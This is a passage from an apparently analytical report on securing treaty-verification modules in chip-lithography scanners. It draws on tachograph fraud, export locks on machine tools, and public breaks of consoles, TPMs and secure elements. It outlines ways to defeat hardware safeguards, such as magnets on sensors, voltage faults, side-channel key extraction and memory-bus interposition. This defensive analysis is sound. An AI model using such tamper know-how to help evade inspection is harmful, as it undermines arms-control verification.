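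The dose control board shows whether the laser fired during the scan. Pulses are 200 microseconds apart, so the board's FPGA has time to copy each reading before the next pulse, although the dose calculation also uses some of that time. If each reading is 16 bytes, 5,000 pulses a second produce 80 kilobytes a second, which an FPGA can easily hash. EUV sources fire about 50,000 times a second, or once every 20 microseconds, so their boards would need faster circuits or would have to add up the pulses before sending anything.

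Using all three sources makes cheating harder than using any one alone. To hide a single field, the host would have to remove its line in the log, its trigger, and about a hundred pulses without leaving a gap. But if all three sources pass through computers the host controls, one well-made simulator could falsify them together.

Sensors with their own keys give the host fewer ways to falsify the readings. The detector that measures the laser pulses, for instance, could contain a small chip that authenticates its output. Falsifying the signal on the cable would then no longer work, so the host would have to open the sensor or interfere with the light. If the host put a filter over the detector to make it read low, the dose control would raise the laser's energy to compensate and overexpose the wafer, and the host would have to correct for this elsewhere. A sensor that controls the exposure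 therefore provides better evidence than an extra one fitted only for the inspector.

No light or position sensor can identify the mask by itself. If the scanner takes the mask's identity from a barcode, the host could put a phone chip's barcode on an AI chip's mask, and the record would be false even though every sensor and signature was genuine. Scanners have a sensor on the wafer stage that measures light coming through the mask and lens, mainly for alignment. Such a sensor might be able to sample the pattern at a few hundred points, and the result could be compared with a measurement of the declared mask. That would be a new use for the sensor, and an inspector would have to examine each declared mask at least once.

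### The tachograph and its magnet

Lorries in Europe have carried sensors with their own cryptographic keys for about twenty years. A tachograph records a lorry's speed and distance and the driver's working and rest hours, so that police can enforce the limits on driving time. It is one of the closest precedents for a recorder in a scanner, because the driver and the haulage company can both earn more by breaking those limits, and they keep the device for years while inspectors see it only occasionally.

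Older tachographs drew a trace on a paper disc. Drivers would pull the fuse or tamper with the recorder, according to Commercial Motor, a British trade magazine. The digital tachograph, which became compulsory in new lorries in 2006, was supposed to stop this.

A truck's digital tachograph has a recorder in the cab and a motion sensor that counts the turns of a rotating part in the gearbox. An approved workshop pairs the two so that they share a secret key and the recorder accepts only that sensor. The sensor sends unencrypted pulses over one wire, so the recorder can show the speed immediately. It also sends an encrypted count over another wire, and the recorder compares this count with the number of pulses it received. If someone cuts the first wire and feeds in slower pulses, the two counts no longer match. The workshop also seals the sensor in place, and each driver inserts a personal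 smart card.

The same arrangement would suit a scanner. The laser's energy detector could send unauthenticated readings to the dose board at full speed and an authenticated total to the module after each field, which would keep the cryptography out of the control loop.

Drivers cheated the digital tachograph with magnets and, like the attackers of Nikon's camera, didn't have to break the cryptography. The sensor detects changes in a magnetic field, so a strong magnet beside it can stop it detecting movement. The pulses and the encrypted count then stop together, so they still agree, and the recorder shows the driver resting while the lorry is on the motorway. Commercial Motor was reporting this in 2010.

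The European Commission (2011) found several other weaknesses when it prepared to revise the rules. The seals did not reliably show tampering, and the encryption had vulnerabilities. Drivers misused the cards, such as by working a second shift on a colleague's card. Some workshops were fraudulent or negligent, which is serious because the workshop pairs the sensor and sets the calibration that turns pulses into kilometres. The Commission also blamed weak enforcement. Officers' training varied by country, they had access to limited data, and the penalties did too little to deter cheating.

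All of these have counterparts in a scanner. Putting a false barcode on a mask is much like using a colleague's card. Service engineers would have the workshop's role, since they would replace sensors and pair the new ones with the module. A treaty would have to specify who employs them.

The redesigns mostly added independent measurements. SOE's *Do you feel lucky*, an article from a British engineering society, explains that newer tachographs receive a second motion signal from the anti-lock brakes or a similar source. If a magnet stops the gearbox sensor from detecting motion while the wheels are turning, the tachograph records a motion data error. The later smart tachograph, compulsory in vehicles first registered from 15 June 2019, also uses satellite positioning, and current EU rules require it to check the motion sensor against other information. A paper from the Council of the European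 Union describes a second version that automatically records border crossings and the vehicle's position during loading and unloading, and communicates better with roadside officers.

The amount of remaining tachograph fraud is hard to estimate. ROADPOL's *Manipulating Tachographs On the Rise*, from a network of European traffic police, reports 72,451 violations during one control week in the COVID-19 pandemic. Police held 1,889 vehicles until the problem was fixed. The violation rate was 26.93 percent, but this seems to cover all kinds of offences, not just tachograph fraud. Roadside checks would also give a poor estimate of fraud because officers tend to stop suspicious vehicles and a successful fraud looks like an honest record. Taking apart the sensors of randomly chosen lorries would give a better estimate. That would be a large job for Europe's lorries, but inspectors could do it with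 a sample of a few hundred scanners.

The tachograph's history supports putting keys in the sensors, since this defeated the simplest attack on the cable. It also suggests that a host would then target the sensor itself and the people who service it, and a scanner's host would be far more capable than a truck driver. But a truck drives just as well when its motion sensor stops detecting movement, while a scanner's designers could make sure that the scanner works less well when its sensors are disabled.

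### Making the scanner need the module

To be tied to the scanner, the module has to supply something that the scanner can't print without, such as the encrypted machine constants suggested earlier. The simplest method would be for the control software to require the module's approval before each wafer, but a host that can alter the software would remove that check. Even if the module supplies something essential, the host may be able to copy it.

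If the module decrypts the constants when the scanner starts and sends them to the workstation, the host could copy them from the workstation's memory and run the scanner without the module from then on. The copy would go out of date as the machine drifted, but factories calibrate machines routinely, so the host might be able to measure new values itself. Releasing the constants this way would mainly protect against a host that is careless or lacks good engineers.

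The module could instead keep the constants and do part of the calculation. The scanner would send it the measurements of each wafer and receive only the corrections. This is practical for corrections that the scanner needs once per wafer, because the module has seconds to reply, but not for the fast control loops. The host could still work out the constants from the answers. In the simplest case, each correction is a weighted sum of n measurements,

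y = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ

where the module keeps the weights a₁ to aₙ secret. Every wafer gives the host one equation, and n sufficiently different wafers are enough to solve for all the weights. With 1,000 weights and a wafer every 36 seconds, this would take 10 hours. Noise would increase the number of wafers needed, and a more complicated formula could increase it a lot, but the host can collect data for years and only needs an approximation good enough to print working chips.

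Firmware keys are harder to copy if the boards' processors can decrypt firmware internally. At each start-up, the module would send each board an encrypted key, which the processor would use to decrypt the firmware. The host would then get nothing useful by tapping the cables. It would have to extract the firmware from a chip, but one success would be enough, because every board of that type runs the same code. Security engineers call an attack that carries over to every device of the same design a class break. Many boards also store the code they are running in separate memory chips, where the host could read it unless the processor encrypts that memory too.

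Another approach is to send single-use permissions. The module and the dose board would share a key, which the module would use to calculate a fresh code for each field. The board would let the laser fire only if the code was correct. Even a cheap chip is fast enough for this. Old codes would not work again, so the host would have to alter the board's firmware or replace the board. The protection would then depend on how strong the board's secure boot is and how hard it is to build a substitute board.

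The best design would probably combine one-use codes with encrypted firmware, on boards whose function is hard to reproduce. A separate relay that only switched the laser on and off would be easy to bypass with a piece of wire. If the chip that checks the code also calculates the dose, the host has to reproduce that calculation to bypass the check. This would not stop a state willing to spend years on the problem, but bypassing the check could then take engineering work rather than just unplugging a part.

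### Locks on exported machine tools

Exporters have tried this kind of lock on machine tools, the computer-controlled machines that cut metal parts. The best machine tools can make parts for missiles or uranium-enrichment centrifuges, so governments control their export. Several makers fit a relocation detector, which disables the machine when someone moves it. The owner then has to ask the maker for a new passcode.

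American Machinist's *Machine Tools as WMDs* reports that the Japanese-linked company Marubeni Citizen fitted detectors to machines bound for Asian countries from 2001 and to all its new machines from April 2007. Yamazaki Mazak put them on every new machine later that year. Its American president, Brian Papke, admitted in American Machinist's *Yamazaki initiative supports social responsibility and export compliance* (2007) that some customers might be reluctant to buy a machine with a detector.

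Japan's economy ministry, METI, gave exporters an incentive to use devices that disable a machine when it is moved. Under a November 2009 METI notice on prior consent, the maker had to guarantee that the machine would stop working if anyone moved it to another factory, building or floor, and had to control the passcode. In return, the buyer's written pledge could leave out the duty to get consent in advance for moves within the country, if ownership and the right of use did not change. The maker would still ask the exporter for consent before giving out a passcode.

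*Export Control*, by the large German-Japanese maker DMG MORI, describes the company's stricter procedure. The company registers the satellite coordinates of the site where the machine is due to go. An employee then visits the site, takes the coordinates again, and confirms that they match before anyone can unlock the machine. The visit lets the employee check that the device is still attached to the right machine, which the device can't check for itself.

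No good figure exists for how often the locks fail. The Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association and CISTEC (2021), an industry group and a Japanese export-control centre, wrote to METI that machine tools accounted for most breaches of buyers' pledges. They asked METI not to count a breach if the detector had locked the machine, since a locked machine can't cut anything. As proof, they proposed photographs of the machine, the lock message on its display, and the serial number. A dishonest owner could easily stage these, or unlock the machine the day after taking them, so a signed message from the lock would be better evidence.

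Reporting from Russia suggests that the locks deter some buyers but not all. In June 2024 the investigative outlet IStories published conversations between a reporter posing as a customer and Dalkos, a Russian supplier of foreign machines. Dalkos arranges a fictitious sale to a company in a neighbouring country, which obtains the activation key from the maker. An employee said that Dalkos tells customers it can't deliver machines with location tracking, but that very rich clients had found specialists who could disable the trackers. The reporter then found a company that promised to do it for 500,000 to 1 million roubles (about $5,600 to $11,200), but nobody tested whether it could.

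Other evidence that existing locks failed is weaker than it looks. Ukrainian intelligence identified 1,400 Western machine tools in 160 Russian weapons plants, and more came from DMG MORI than from any other maker, according to the Ukrainian group StateWatch. But about 80 percent of them probably arrived before the full-scale invasion of 2022, and the company had its own factory in Russia, so many may have reached the plants without anyone having to defeat a lock. The Kyiv Independent's *Japan finds Russian military got banned machine tools through Chinese companies* reports that over 300 machines from the Japanese maker Tsugami went missing after their sale to seven Chinese companies. Investigators have traced about 30 to Russia. Nobody can disable the missing machines remotely, which is a reason to build better locks but doesn't prove that existing ones failed.

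A lock also depends on the people who can open it or sell the machines without approval. In a statement about its Russian business, DMG MORI said that employees there had sold 122 Russian-made machines without the knowledge of authorised management. Locks can also hinder honest owners. Techdirt's *Latest Twist On DRM Of Physical Products* describes someone who owned a Mori Seiki milling machine outright and found that it would not restart after any move without a code from the maker.

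Disabling the module in a scanner should be harder than disabling the relocation detector in a machine tool. A machine tool can cut without a satellite receiver, so a specialist only has to remove the lock or make the controller register that the machine hasn't moved. In a scanner, the designers could tie the module to the dose calculation and to firmware on several boards. However, the host would be much richer than the buyers IStories describes, and a commercial lock can be disabled for only about $10,000.

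### Proof printed on the chip

If the chip itself carried evidence of how it was made, an inspector could check the product as well as the scanner's records. In *Fab Forensics*, Bloom, Narahari and Simha propose something similar to help chip designers detect tampering by rogue factory employees.

Their scheme covers the steps before the scanner. Each workstation that edits the design or prepares the masks has a TPM that keeps a running hash of the work, including who made each change, where and when. The mask printer adds a serial number for the production run. The final hash, or the whole log, then becomes part of the mask, and the scanner prints it on an unused area of every chip. An inspector could read it later with an imaging instrument. Alternatively, the designers could build it into a small circuit that anyone can read through one of the chip's pins.

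A full log takes up little space. Bloom and colleagues estimate that it needs roughly n(x + y + z + h) transistors, where n is the number of logged changes and x, y, z and h are the bits needed for the user, place, time and hash. With 32, 16, 64 and 256 bits, a thousand changes would need about 368,000 transistors, while a large AI chip has tens of billions.

For a treaty, such a code could help expose a false mask label. An inspector who bought an AI chip on the open market could read the code to learn which registered masks had supposedly produced it. But Bloom and colleagues trust the factory's owner and assume the attacker cannot tamper with the hardware, whereas a treaty inspector has to suspect the owner. A host that makes its own masks could copy a valid code onto an undeclared mask.

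The code can't show how many chips the scanner printed either, because the mask is a fixed plate that prints the same code on every chip. To give each chip its own number, the scanner would need a second mask with digits on it and would have to expose the digits one at a time. A ten-digit number on each of a wafer's 60 chips would take 600 extra exposures. At 0.6 seconds each, they would add six minutes to the 12 minutes of scanner time that a wafer needs for 20 passes, which would cut the scanner's output by a third.

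A scanner can vary the position of a field without changing the mask, so the module could in principle hide a code in small shifts. If a layer tolerated four distinguishable positions, each field would carry two bits, and ten such layers would give each chip a 20-bit code. An inspector would need to measure shifts of a few nanometres inside a finished chip, and the factory would have to give up some of its margin for error. The host could also repeat the shifts from a recorded wafer on an unrecorded one. Finding two chips with the same code would not prove that the host had done this, because there are only about a million 20-bit codes and the scanner prints more chips than that in a year.

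Factories give chips individual numbers, usually by setting tiny fuses during testing, but these are added after the scanner has finished and don't prove that the exposure record is complete. Bloom and colleagues also point to hardware metering, which lets a chip's designer track or activate each chip separately. In some versions, every chip leaves the factory locked and needs a code from the designer to work, so the designer can count the chips it has unlocked. This could help when a factory makes chips for a foreign company that the inspector trusts, but a state that designs its own chips could leave the lock out.

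## How long have secure chips and modules resisted people who hold the machine?

No public source describes a scanner with a secure module, so there is no record of how long such a module can protect its key from the host. But people have spent decades attacking game consoles, smartcards and security chips that they own. Some of these devices were broken within about a year. The first Xbox One lasted more than twelve years, and there is no public record of anyone breaking the physical protection of IBM's 4758.

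### Twelve devices in their owners' hands

Most of the console dates in the table come from *Breaking the console*, a history by Prado, an embedded-systems engineer. A break here means a published way to run unapproved code from start-up or to extract or misuse secret keys. Researchers seldom report how many devices they used up, so the table mentions this only where something is known.

| Device | Released | Public break | Kind of attack | What it took |
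|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM 4758 | 1997 | None of the hardware | Misuse of its banking commands | Several years of work by a university group |
| Xbox | 2001 | 2002 | Tapping the wires between two chips | A home-made circuit board and a programmable chip |
| Xbox 360 | 2005 | 2011 | Disturbing the processor during start-up | Cheap electronics |
| Infineon chip used in TPMs | Mid-2000s | 2010 | Probing inside the opened chip | An ion-beam microscope and about six months |
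| PlayStation 3 | 2006 | 2010 | Exploiting a mistake in Sony's signatures | Any two signatures |
| Infineon chips with a flawed library | About 2010 | 2024 | Measuring emissions | €11,000 of equipment, a look-alike card for practice, and minutes with each device |
| Xbox One | 2013 | 2026 | Voltage faults | About two years, more than one test board, and up to millions of restarts |
| PlayStation 4 | 2013 | None of the hardware root of trust | Software attacks after start-up | Flaws in the browser and network code |
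| AMD's built-in TPM | 2013 | 2023 | Voltage faults | Two to three hours with each computer |
| NXP chip in Google's Titan key | By 2015 | 2021 | Side-channel measurements | Physical access to the key |
| Nintendo Switch | 2017 | 2018 | Exploiting a flaw in the start-up code | A piece of wire and a USB connection |
| Intel Xeon server processor, fifth generation | 2023 | 2025 | Tapping the wires to the memory | Under $1,000 of equipment |

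Several of these attackers never opened a chip. The original Xbox kept its secret start-up code in one chip and sent it unencrypted to the processor in another. Microsoft had assumed that the signals between the chips were too fast for anyone to tap. Huang (2002), in *Keeping Secrets in Hardware*, considered opening the chip but rejected this as difficult, expensive and slow. Commercial equipment for recording the signals cost over $25,000. Huang instead designed a circuit board that cost $33 to make and connected it to a programmable chip. A suitable one cost about $50.

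A similar weakness turned up in servers more than twenty years later. Intel and AMD server processors can set aside protected areas, often called enclaves, whose contents are meant to stay secret even from the computer's administrator. The processor encrypts these contents before sending them to the memory chips. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, recorded the encrypted data on its way to memory, worked out the key that Intel servers use for attestation, and signed false reports with it. Earlier work had put the cost of the recording equipment at around $170,000, but theirs cost less than $1,000.

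Intel (2025) responded that its product is not meant to resist physical attacks of this type. AMD takes the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and plans no fix. That may be reasonable for a guarded data centre, but a scanner's host always has physical access. The continuous attestation proposed earlier for a scanner's workstation relies on this kind of processor, so the workstation would also need a tamper-sensing enclosure.

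Other attackers take measurements while the chip works. Its power use and radio emissions vary slightly with the calculation, and enough measurements can reveal a key. Engineers call such a leak a side channel. In 2024 the security company NinjaLab published one, EUCLEAK, in the cryptographic library that Infineon uses in its secure elements and TPMs. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years, through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest levels. A few minutes of measurements close to the chip are enough to extract a key, and Candid.Technology's *Yubikey security keys found vulnerable to side-channel attacks* puts the cost of the equipment at €11,000. NinjaLab had already copied Google's Titan security key in 2021 through a flaw in an NXP chip, according to Roche's *EUCLEAK*. A certificate is therefore weak evidence that a chip resists attacks its evaluators did not think of.

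Attackers have also broken TPMs by going inside the chip or disturbing its power supply. In 2010 the American researcher Christopher Tarnovsky announced that he had tapped the internal wiring of an Infineon chip used in TPMs. The work took about six months, according to press reports at the time. In *faulTPM* (2023), Jacob, Werling and colleagues attacked the TPM that AMD builds into its processors. They used voltage faults to extract a secret unique to each processor, which let them read everything the TPM had stored.

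Expensive modules have resisted physical attacks better. Anderson writes in *Tamper Resistance* that the attacks he has seen on high-end systems exploited logical flaws rather than physical ones. In 2019, for example, two researchers found a flaw in a Gemalto module by testing an emulator that came with its developer kit. They confirmed it on a real module and wrote code that could install new firmware and copy out all the secrets. A scanner's module should be easier to protect from such attacks than a bank's, because it needs only a few commands. Most of the known flaws in the 4758's banking software arose because it had to stay compatible with older devices.

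Barriers that sense intrusion can also fail. In 2018 Anderson's colleague Sergei Skorobogatov exposed a working, battery-powered chip in a commercial security token, which showed that a good laboratory can attack live circuits behind wires set in epoxy. Nobody has published a similar result against the 4758's mesh.

### How Microsoft protected the Xbox One

The Xbox One is the closest of these cases to a scanner module, because Microsoft designed it to resist its owner. Companies often sell consoles at a loss and earn the money back on games, so piracy can ruin them. 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019) summarises a talk on the design by Tony Chen, one of the console's security architects. The owner can connect anything to any pin. Only the main processor chip is worth trusting, because its 28-nanometre features are too small to modify economically. The processor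 therefore has to treat everything it reads from the disk, the flash memory and even the working memory as possibly false.

Microsoft also considered its protection sufficient if modifying a console cost more than ten games, or about $600. The designers assumed nobody would spend thousands of dollars on the tools chipmakers use to analyse their own products. A scanner's host already owns those tools. At the $10,000 per chip assumed earlier, even the smaller violation of 10,000 AI chips would be worth $100 million.

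Microsoft could replace most of the Xbox One's software. Thinkst's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), the abstract of the talk that announced the break, explains that someone who broke one version of the operating system could not use that version to decrypt or run later updates. But Microsoft could not change the boot ROM in the chip's security processor after manufacture.

Microsoft therefore kept the boot ROM small and reviewed it heavily. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The "Unhackable" Xbox One*, it takes up about 64 kilobytes, about 19 of which are code. The security processor checks two signatures on the next stage and can confine each part of the start-up code to its own area of memory. Its debugging connections are off. It also pauses at random, so an attacker cannot easily predict when a given step will happen. The CyberSec Guru's *How the Xbox One Was Finally Hacked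 After 12 Years* counts 37 such pauses, which make up about half of the roughly 300,000 instructions the processor runs at this stage.

### The 2026 break

Markus Gaasedelen presented the break at a conference in 2026. He had started work in early 2024 and had never attempted this kind of attack. He briefly lowered the chip's supply voltage at two moments during start-up, which made the processor skip steps. One voltage drop removed the barriers between areas of memory, and the other made the processor run his code. Each drop worked about 1 percent of the time, so both worked together in about one in 10,000 attempts.

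Finding the right settings was the hard part. It took between 100,000 and several million automatic restarts, which wore out memory chips on his test boards. He also used AI to write emulators that imitated parts of the console. Repeating the attack is much easier than discovering it. It needs only a hobbyist's microcontroller and some soldering, and it succeeds within about half an hour. Pure Xbox's *The Day Has Finally Arrived* (2026) still calls it unlikely that ordinary owners will try it.

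Microsoft can't fix the affected consoles with an update, because the weakness is in the silicon. But KitGuru reports that the attack works only on the 2013 model, not on the Xbox One S, One X or later Series consoles. By the end of 2014, about a year after launch, Microsoft had switched on circuits that detect sudden drops in voltage. Later chips also divide the start-up work between two processors.

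These revisions protected new consoles from this attack, but consoles already sold stayed vulnerable. The revisions do not show that the newer chips would withstand two years of similar work. Gaasedelen has no plans to attack those chips, and he suspects that voltage faults might defeat their monitoring circuits as well.

### How much of the twelve years was neglect?

*The 'Unhackable' Xbox One Finally Got Hacked* (2026) argues that the console went unhacked for so long mainly because few people had a reason to attack it. Nearly all of its games were also available on PCs, so pirates could get them there. Owners could also pay $19 to switch on an official developer mode and run their own programs, which removed another common motive for hacking. However, TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* reports that numerous attempts failed over the decade, though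 it describes none of them.

The objection seems largely right. Gaasedelen was new to the method and needed about two years, so there may have been no comparable attempt on the boot ROM for about ten of the twelve years. AMD, which built the console's chip with Microsoft, also introduced its own security processor in 2013. Jacob and colleagues published an attack on the PC version, also using voltage faults, three years before anyone announced a break of the console. The Xbox One probably had more protection against such faults, but the general approach was already public.

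The PlayStation 4, released in the same year, has a similar problem as evidence. Prado knows of no widely documented break of its hardware root of trust, but attackers could take control of the console through software flaws after it had started, so they had less need to attack the hardware.

Smartcards show what can happen when attackers gain a motive. In 1986, when Anderson worked in banking, a salesman assured him that the cards were secure because the machinery for making them cost $20 million. For years hardly anyone had a reason to test this, since someone who hacked the SIM card in their own phone could only charge calls to their own account.

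Satellite broadcasters began using smartcards to control who could watch. According to *Tamper Resistance*, many people across Europe had been watching *Star Trek* on British channels, which suddenly encrypted it in 1993. Viewers in Germany and some other countries could not buy a legal subscription. Computer science students started looking for weaknesses, and pirates sold forged cards openly in countries that had not yet banned them. Anderson writes that in the late 1990s "everything got broken".

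A scanner's module, like a pay-TV card, would face a motivated opponent from the first day. Gaasedelen's two years of work are therefore a better guide to how long it might last than the console's twelve years on the market. But that is only one case, and a well-equipped team might have been quicker.

### Breaks that nobody announces

Most of the attackers in the table wanted people to know what they had done. A state that extracted a scanner's key would want to keep that secret, because forged records are useful only while the inspector believes them. The time until a device's first public break is therefore an upper limit on how long it resisted attack.

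The Xbox One itself may be an example. According to 3mdeb's notes from 2019, Chen described a group who bought several consoles, removed the chip's layers one by one, and worked out where to drill to disable its protections. The notes say the group succeeded. The abstract of a talk Chen gave that year, *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* (Chen, 2019), says that hackers had not cracked the console for piracy or cheating. Both accounts could be true if the group kept its method private or the method was too expensive for pirates.

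Some successful attacks become known only through leaks. Edward Snowden's documents revealed that the British intelligence agency GCHQ had copied the keys of millions of SIM cards from the manufacturer Gemalto. GCHQ attacked the system that loaded keys into the cards, so it didn't need to break the cards themselves. A scanner module that generates its own key, as the 4758 does, would avoid that weakness.

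Companies that sell access to locked devices also keep their methods secret. In 2016 the FBI said it could not unlock an iPhone used by an attacker in San Bernardino, California, without Apple's help. The FBI then found a commercial supplier that could. *Tamper Resistance* identifies the supplier as Cellebrite, but the *Washington Post* later named Azimuth Security. In both accounts, the supplier used a flaw that it had not made public.

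Even researchers who intend to publish usually give the manufacturer time to respond. SC Media reports that the private disclosure of EUCLEAK began on 19 April 2024, and Yubico, whose security keys contain the affected chip, issued its statement on 3 September. For over four months, a few people knew about an attack that worked on many devices. An inspector would have to assume that a hostile laboratory could know about such a flaw for much longer.

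Failed attacks rarely lead to a paper or a conference talk, so a list of public breaks leaves out many devices that resisted. The table therefore probably makes secure hardware look easier to break than it is, and makes the broken devices seem to have lasted longer than they did. It can't provide a failure rate for scanner modules.

### What a chipmaker could do

A scanner's host would rank at the top of the funded organisations, the strongest group in IBM's classification of attackers. Anderson notes that IBM's groups have since become less distinct, because individuals can now rent equipment that only large organisations used to have. An ion-beam workstation, which can cut and rebuild the wiring inside a chip, rents for about $100 an hour. A chipmaker has such machines in its own failure-analysis laboratory, with staff who use them every day.

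The laboratory would also have electron microscopes. In 2016 Skorobogatov and two colleagues showed that a recent microscope could read the stored contents of a typical security chip directly, with only about half a dozen wrong bits in 256K of memory. Commercial laboratories in China reconstruct a chip's circuits for about 30 cents a gate. A typical smartcard chip has about 100,000 gates, so a complete copy to study in a simulator would cost about $30,000.

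Security chips also use old manufacturing technology. Anderson wrote in 2019 that most had features of about 100 nanometres, while makers of test equipment were preparing for chips with 9-nanometre features. Engineers who look for defects in the most advanced chips should find a secure element's features comparatively large.

In 2001 Anderson knew of no technology that could make a smartcard resist a skilled and determined attacker. By 2007 he estimated that an attack could involve a year's delay and cost over a million dollars, and it might still fail. In 2019 he thought that attackers were catching up again, and that the cost of copying a card would fall through the tens of thousands of dollars and perhaps into the thousands. A host could easily afford any of these sums, but they apply to single chips, and nobody has published a comparable figure for an HSM with an active mesh.

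Unlike console hackers, the host may have few modules to practise on. Gaasedelen could replace worn-out parts and keep going, but a module that senses an intrusion erases its key, and the inspector would count the replacements.

Attackers have found ways around such shortages. NinjaLab developed the EUCLEAK attack on an old smartcard that had a chip similar to the target's and let researchers run their own programs. The researchers who broke the Gemalto module started with an emulator. If the scanner module used a commercial chip, the host could buy thousands of copies through ordinary distributors and experiment in private. A custom chip would prevent this, but fewer independent researchers would have looked for its flaws.

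The other disadvantage is that failure could have serious consequences. A console hacker who ruins a console loses a few hundred dollars, but a host caught attacking a module might face sanctions or the collapse of the treaty. Suppose the host has an attack that works 90 percent of the time and needs the keys of 20 scanners. The chance of succeeding on all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent, and on average two modules would erase their keys.

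That might still not expose the host. At the rate assumed earlier of one false alarm per module every ten years, 20 untampered modules would also produce about two erasures a year. A host could spread its attacks over several years and blame the failures on batteries or heat. Examining the dead modules in a laboratory could reveal cutting or drilling, but side-channel and voltage attacks may leave no visible damage.

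A restart count could also reveal some attacks. An attack that succeeds once in 10,000 restarts would take about 28 hours at one restart every ten seconds. If the signed replies included the count, a sudden jump of several thousand would be hard to explain. But the count would have to be kept in hardware that operates before the code under attack runs, because otherwise a host that controlled the module could report any number.

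A chipmaker with state support could probably extract a key from an unprotected secure element, given some samples and a year or two. It is much less clear whether it could do the same to a well-made HSM without triggering the alarm. Nobody has done so publicly, but a laboratory that had done it in secret would have no reason to disclose it.

### A 5 percent chance each year

Inspectors would want to know the chance that a module is still secure after a given time. A dozen very different devices are too few to estimate this, so the following figures are an illustration and not a forecast. If the host has the same chance p of breaking the module each year, the chance that the module survives t years is

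S(t) = (1 − p)ᵗ

If a module has a 5 percent chance of being broken each year, the chance that it is still secure is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent, after ten years and 36 percent after twenty. It falls to one half after about 13.5 years.

| Chance of a break each year | Still secure after 10 years | Still secure after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | 67% |
| 5% | 60% | 36% |
| 10% | 35% | 12% |
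| 20% | 11% | 1% |

A yearly risk that sounds small can therefore become serious over the life of a scanner, and it probably grows because the hardware stays the same while attackers get better tools. Around 2001 Anderson advised Actel on a secure programmable chip, and the designers included countermeasures against all the attacks they knew. By 2009 Skorobogatov could almost read out its keys by using a light sensor sold to amateur astronomers to detect the faint light that transistors give off when they switch. If the yearly chance of a break were 5 percent for the first ten years and 10 percent for the next ten, only 21 percent of modules would survive twenty years, compared with 36 percent if it stayed at 5 percent.

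The formula also doesn't show when the inspector would discover a break. After ten years at 5 percent a year, there would be a 40 percent chance that the host could sign anything, and the signatures would look the same as before.

### One attack, every scanner

The same percentages apply to a whole fleet only if the modules break independently of one another. In that case, if a host had 100 scanners, each with its own module, and each module had a 5 percent chance of being broken each year, about 60 modules would still be secure after ten years. The inspector could not be sure which ones, but most of the records would be reliable, and the host would have to keep the output of the 40 compromised scanners consistent with that of the other 60.

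Modules of the same design do not fail independently, because a single method of attack, called a class break, can work against all of them. A host that finds one may go from having no keys to having all of them.

| After 10 years, with 100 modules | Independent breaks | One class break |
|---|---|---|
| Average number still secure | 60 | 60 |
| Chance that all are secure | Practically zero | 60% |
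| Chance that none is secure | Practically zero | 40% |

The averages are identical, but the second case is far more dangerous for a treaty and makes backup hardware less useful. If each scanner had two modules and breaks were independent, the chance of losing both within ten years would be 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 percent. If the modules are identical, the chance is 40 percent, the same as for one module. A second module of the same design therefore helps if a battery dies but adds little protection against a capable host.

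A break spreads faster when many devices rely on the same key. Huang warned in 2002 about putting the same secret in a large number of identical devices, as Microsoft had done with the original Xbox. Sony failed to use a fresh random number for each PlayStation 3 software signature, which let attackers calculate the private signing key. Every console trusted that key, and Sony could not easily revoke it.

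If each module has its own key, the host has to repeat the attack on every scanner, but this may not take long. At three hours each, the upper figure for AMD's TPM, 100 modules would take one person 300 hours, or less than eight weeks of work. EUCLEAK needs only minutes per device. Other people can learn a published method. In late 2024, within months of EUCLEAK's publication, the security company NCC Group took up a request to reproduce it (Kondziela, 2025, *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks*).

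Separate keys are not enough if the inspector accepts any genuine key for any machine. After Chuang and colleagues extracted one Intel server's key, they could sign false attestations for a computer with no protection. They suggest that users accept only specific processors in places known to be secure. Tying each key to one scanner, as suggested earlier, would partly achieve this, since a key stolen from a spare module would then be useless elsewhere.

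Using modules of different designs would also help, though different brands may have the same weakness. EUCLEAK affected both security keys and TPMs because they ran the same Infineon library. In 1998 the cryptographer Paul Kocher announced a method for finding keys from a chip's power use, and according to *Tamper Resistance*, every smartcard then on the market was highly vulnerable to it. The industry took a couple of years to develop countermeasures.

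Each scanner could have two modules from different makers, both of which would have to sign every record. With a 5 percent yearly risk for each design, the chance that the host could break both within ten years would be 16 percent if the designs had nothing in common and 40 percent if every attack worked on both. The true figure would probably be in between.

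## How could the protection last for a scanner's working life?

Scanners outlast most of the parts that would protect their records. ASML has reported that about 95 percent of the systems it sold over the past 30 years are still in use. It also refurbishes and resells machines from its PAS 5500 line, which it launched in 1991. Many of the systems in the 95 percent figure are young because ASML's sales have grown, so the figure doesn't show how long one machine lasts. But so few are out of use that treaty drafters should plan to protect a scanner's records for 20 or 30 years, possibly under several owners.

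The table gives typical figures for commercial security products, since none exist for scanner modules.

| Part of the protection | Typical life |
|---|---|
| Backup battery | 5 to 10 years |
| FIPS 140-3 certificate | 5 years, unless the maker renews it |
| Secure chip | 10 to 25 years before stored data may fade, though attackers may break it sooner |
| Signature algorithm | No fixed limit; NIST disallowed the original IBM 4758's 1,024-bit RSA signatures about 16 years after the card went on sale |

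Batteries and certificates run out on predictable dates, but a cryptographic algorithm can fail without warning, in every module that uses it at once.

### Cryptography that nobody can update

A broken signature algorithm is worse than a stolen key. A digital signature is secure only if nobody can work out the private key from the public key, which the host can easily get. If the algorithm is broken, the host can calculate the module's private key on its own computers without touching the module. The tamper sensors would detect nothing, and a laboratory that later took the module apart would find no damage. The host could also calculate the private key that signs firmware, and secure boot would then accept the host's own software.

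An update can change the algorithm that a module uses to sign exposure records, but the start-up check is much harder to change because it relies on the boot ROM and fuses. A chip like the T4240 has spare keys it can switch to when a leaked key is revoked, but they all use the same algorithm. If that algorithm fails, somebody has to replace the chip, so the designers have to start with an algorithm that will last as long as the hardware.

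NIST uses the term crypto agility for the ability to replace algorithms in software, firmware and hardware without interrupting operations. A boot ROM could have a limited form of it by requiring valid signatures from two algorithms based on different mathematics. If one algorithm failed, the other would still protect the firmware. The drawback is that the ROM would contain more code, and mistakes in that code could not be corrected.

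### The weaknesses announced in December 2026

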